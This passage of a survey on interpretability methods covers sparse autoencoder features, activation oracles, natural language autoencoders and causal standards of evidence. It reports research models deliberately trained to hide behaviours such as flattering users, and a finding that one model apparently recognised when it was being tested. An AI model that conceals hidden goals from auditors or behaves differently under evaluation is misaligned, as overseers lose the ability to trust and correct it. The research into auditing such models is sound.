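Liu and Deng checked their reading of the weights by removing features from the model while it processed text that strongly activated those features. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that wrote equally strongly at the same place. Removing the semantic feature had a larger effect on the score of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic features. A change of 0.8 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.2 if the other scores stay the same.

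The features that failed their standard may still have important functions. Some affect attention, the process by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. One kind concentrates a token's attention on a few other tokens. Removing such features changed the model's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features did, taking the median in each test. A label written from activating passages would not describe this function.

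Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two sides of a feature differ. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and listed the 20 tokens each feature's decoder weights pointed towards most strongly. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens on this list. Its output score measures how likely the listed tokens become when someone turns the feature up.

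Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. A cutoff of only 0.01 on the output score excluded about 60% of the features.

One feature activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Its decoder weights also pointed towards "primary", but turning the feature up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write about hair. A researcher who wanted the model to write about hair would probably not have found this feature by looking at what activated it.

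These scores compare lists of tokens, so they don't measure what percentage of labels are wrong. A feature can work correctly by detecting "primary" to help predict "school". But the scores do show that a label for what activates a feature is a poor guide to its effect. Choosing features with high output scores raised results on a standard steering benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that comparison uses lower baseline scores from an earlier study.

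### Models with planted secrets

A reading is hard to check when nobody knows the correct answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a secret they chose and testing whether someone else can find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being tested, so they relied partly or wholly on its behaviour rather than its internal states. The hidden behaviour was also easier to find when the researchers had planted it by training the model on documents describing it than by training it on demonstrations. A good score on one kind of planted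 behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to performance on another.

Other tests check whether a method can read a secret from activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models as "oracles" that answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. They inserted the activations into the oracle's processing at placeholder tokens, which came before a question in ordinary English. The training included about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after an activation. None of the training activations came from models with planted secrets.

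| Planted secret | Success of the oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A word that the model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about invented people, in open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained oracle |
| Facts about invented people, in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | Other training mixtures did about as well |

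The oracles beat earlier ways of reading activations, but most of their answers were wrong in three of the four tests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses when it has little information, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. If someone asked for an invented person's favourite food, the oracle would give a definite answer each time, and in the open models about six out of seven of those answers would be false.

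The oracle may have failed in some cases because a fact trained into the model's weights won't necessarily appear in a particular set of activations. In the test with invented people, the prompt contained only the person's name, and the model may not have recalled every fact about them while processing it. The trained models answered over 80% of open questions about these facts correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

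The choice of layer matters too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, a 2026 study that used 20 secret words, found that oracles could read the word only within a range of neighbouring layers. This range differed between models, and the three layers used to train the oracles covered only part of it.

A correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone reading the prompt could. Testing with secrets that don't appear in the text makes this less likely. Another remedy is to give the original and trained models the same prompt and read only the difference between their activations, which cancels most of the text's effect. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used this method in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*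 (2026) to recover the secret word from most of the models they tested.

### Descriptions that only have to be reversible

The method that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used doesn't need questions with known answers for its main training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activation close to the original.

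*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that, for three of Anthropic's Claude models, the recovered activations accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. It notes that this score compares vectors and doesn't measure whether the description is true. If the first model always wrote "dog" for recipes and "recipe" for dogs, the second could learn to reverse the swap, and the score would be just as high. Before this training, the developers trained both models on summaries of the text before each activation. They added this step because training was unstable when both models started as copies of the target model, but it may also make such swaps less likely.

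One experiment tested how much the starting point matters by starting an autoencoder on implausible descriptions, such as one that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its final reconstruction score was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained autoencoder. But a language model acting as judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. So the reconstruction score barely distinguishes good descriptions from bad ones, and even the normal autoencoder made mostly implausible claims by the judge's ratings. The write-up of the experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, does not call the claims false, because an odd description could conceivably be true of the network's computation.

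Plausible descriptions can also be wrong, and their errors are harder to catch. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that the describing model may fill gaps with details that usually go together in text but the activation doesn't support. For example, if an activation carries only "a large animal in a field", the description might add that the animal is a brown horse.

Planted secrets provide a better check than reconstruction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained to hint at the words "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying them. Depending on the model, the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. That rate is useful if an auditor reads the descriptions at many positions and one word keeps coming up. But the auditor also needs to know how often a wrong word comes up, since the descriptions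 could repeat the same mistake.

Finding a hidden motive is harder. The website Noqta (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders found a planted motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other methods. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations also suggested that the model recognised it was being tested in about 16% of one set of coding tests and 26% of another, but in under 1% of real conversations. We would expect that difference if the descriptions were accurate, but these cases, unlike the planted motives, have no known answer to check the descriptions against.

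Even a correct description shows only that the activations carry the information, which is the first of Harding's criteria. To show that a model uses the word "moon" when it gives its hints, a researcher would have to remove the information about the moon from the model's activations and check that the hints got worse. Replacing it with information about snow would be a stronger test, because the hints should then point to snow.

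### When causes and effects disagree

A researcher may find that a feature activates on one thing and affects something else, or that a successful probe reads information that the network doesn't seem to use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many apparent conflicts come from asking one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

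| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| **Observation:** certain activations predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes or represents refusal |
| **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this state affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or the effect will occur with new kinds of prompt |
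| **Counterfactual:** a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work for other prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to say more than the evidence supported. Words such as "encodes" are ambiguous, and Joshi and colleagues classified claims by how people usually interpret them, so the result doesn't mean that half the claims were false or that the researchers intended the stronger meaning.

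The third level may be easier to reach in a network than in most of science. A researcher can run a network again on exactly the same prompt with one state changed, whereas nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it. The difficulty is choosing the change. The researcher could set the state to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. These are different hypothetical cases, and they can produce different outputs.

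This approach suggests that the researcher can report two compatible claims about the "primary" feature. The activating inputs are evidence that it detects the word "primary", and the intervention is evidence that it can promote "school". The researcher would have to choose between these claims only to give the feature a single content. In that case, Neander's theory would favour the word it detects, while Millikan's would give more weight to its effect.

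If a probe can read a property from a state but removing that information has no effect, the information may be unused. Before concluding this, the researcher should check whether something else compensates for the removal, and whether the test inputs depend on the property. For example, removing information about whether a subject is plural won't affect a sentence whose verb has the same form either way, such as "walked".

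The opposite case is a direction that changes the output when a researcher adds it to the activations, but that no natural input seems to activate. Joshi and colleagues would call this a way to control the model, not yet evidence that the model represents anything with that direction. A large addition can push activations to values that never occur in normal use. Swapping in values from real inputs, as in causal abstraction, reduces this risk. The researcher can also remove the direction on ordinary inputs. If nothing changes, the model probably doesn't rely on it for those inputs, even if it works well for steering.

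Some researchers argue that if a method works, such as adding a direction that reliably prevents harmful answers, there is no need to establish what the direction represents. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs is a reason to trust a method on others only if it rules out explanations under which the method would fail on those other inputs. For example, probes that use sparse autoencoder features have failed when the type of input changed. Relying on success alone is reasonable for a method that people will use only under the conditions they tested. It is riskier for detecting deception or misuse, where someone may be looking for inputs that the tests didn't include.
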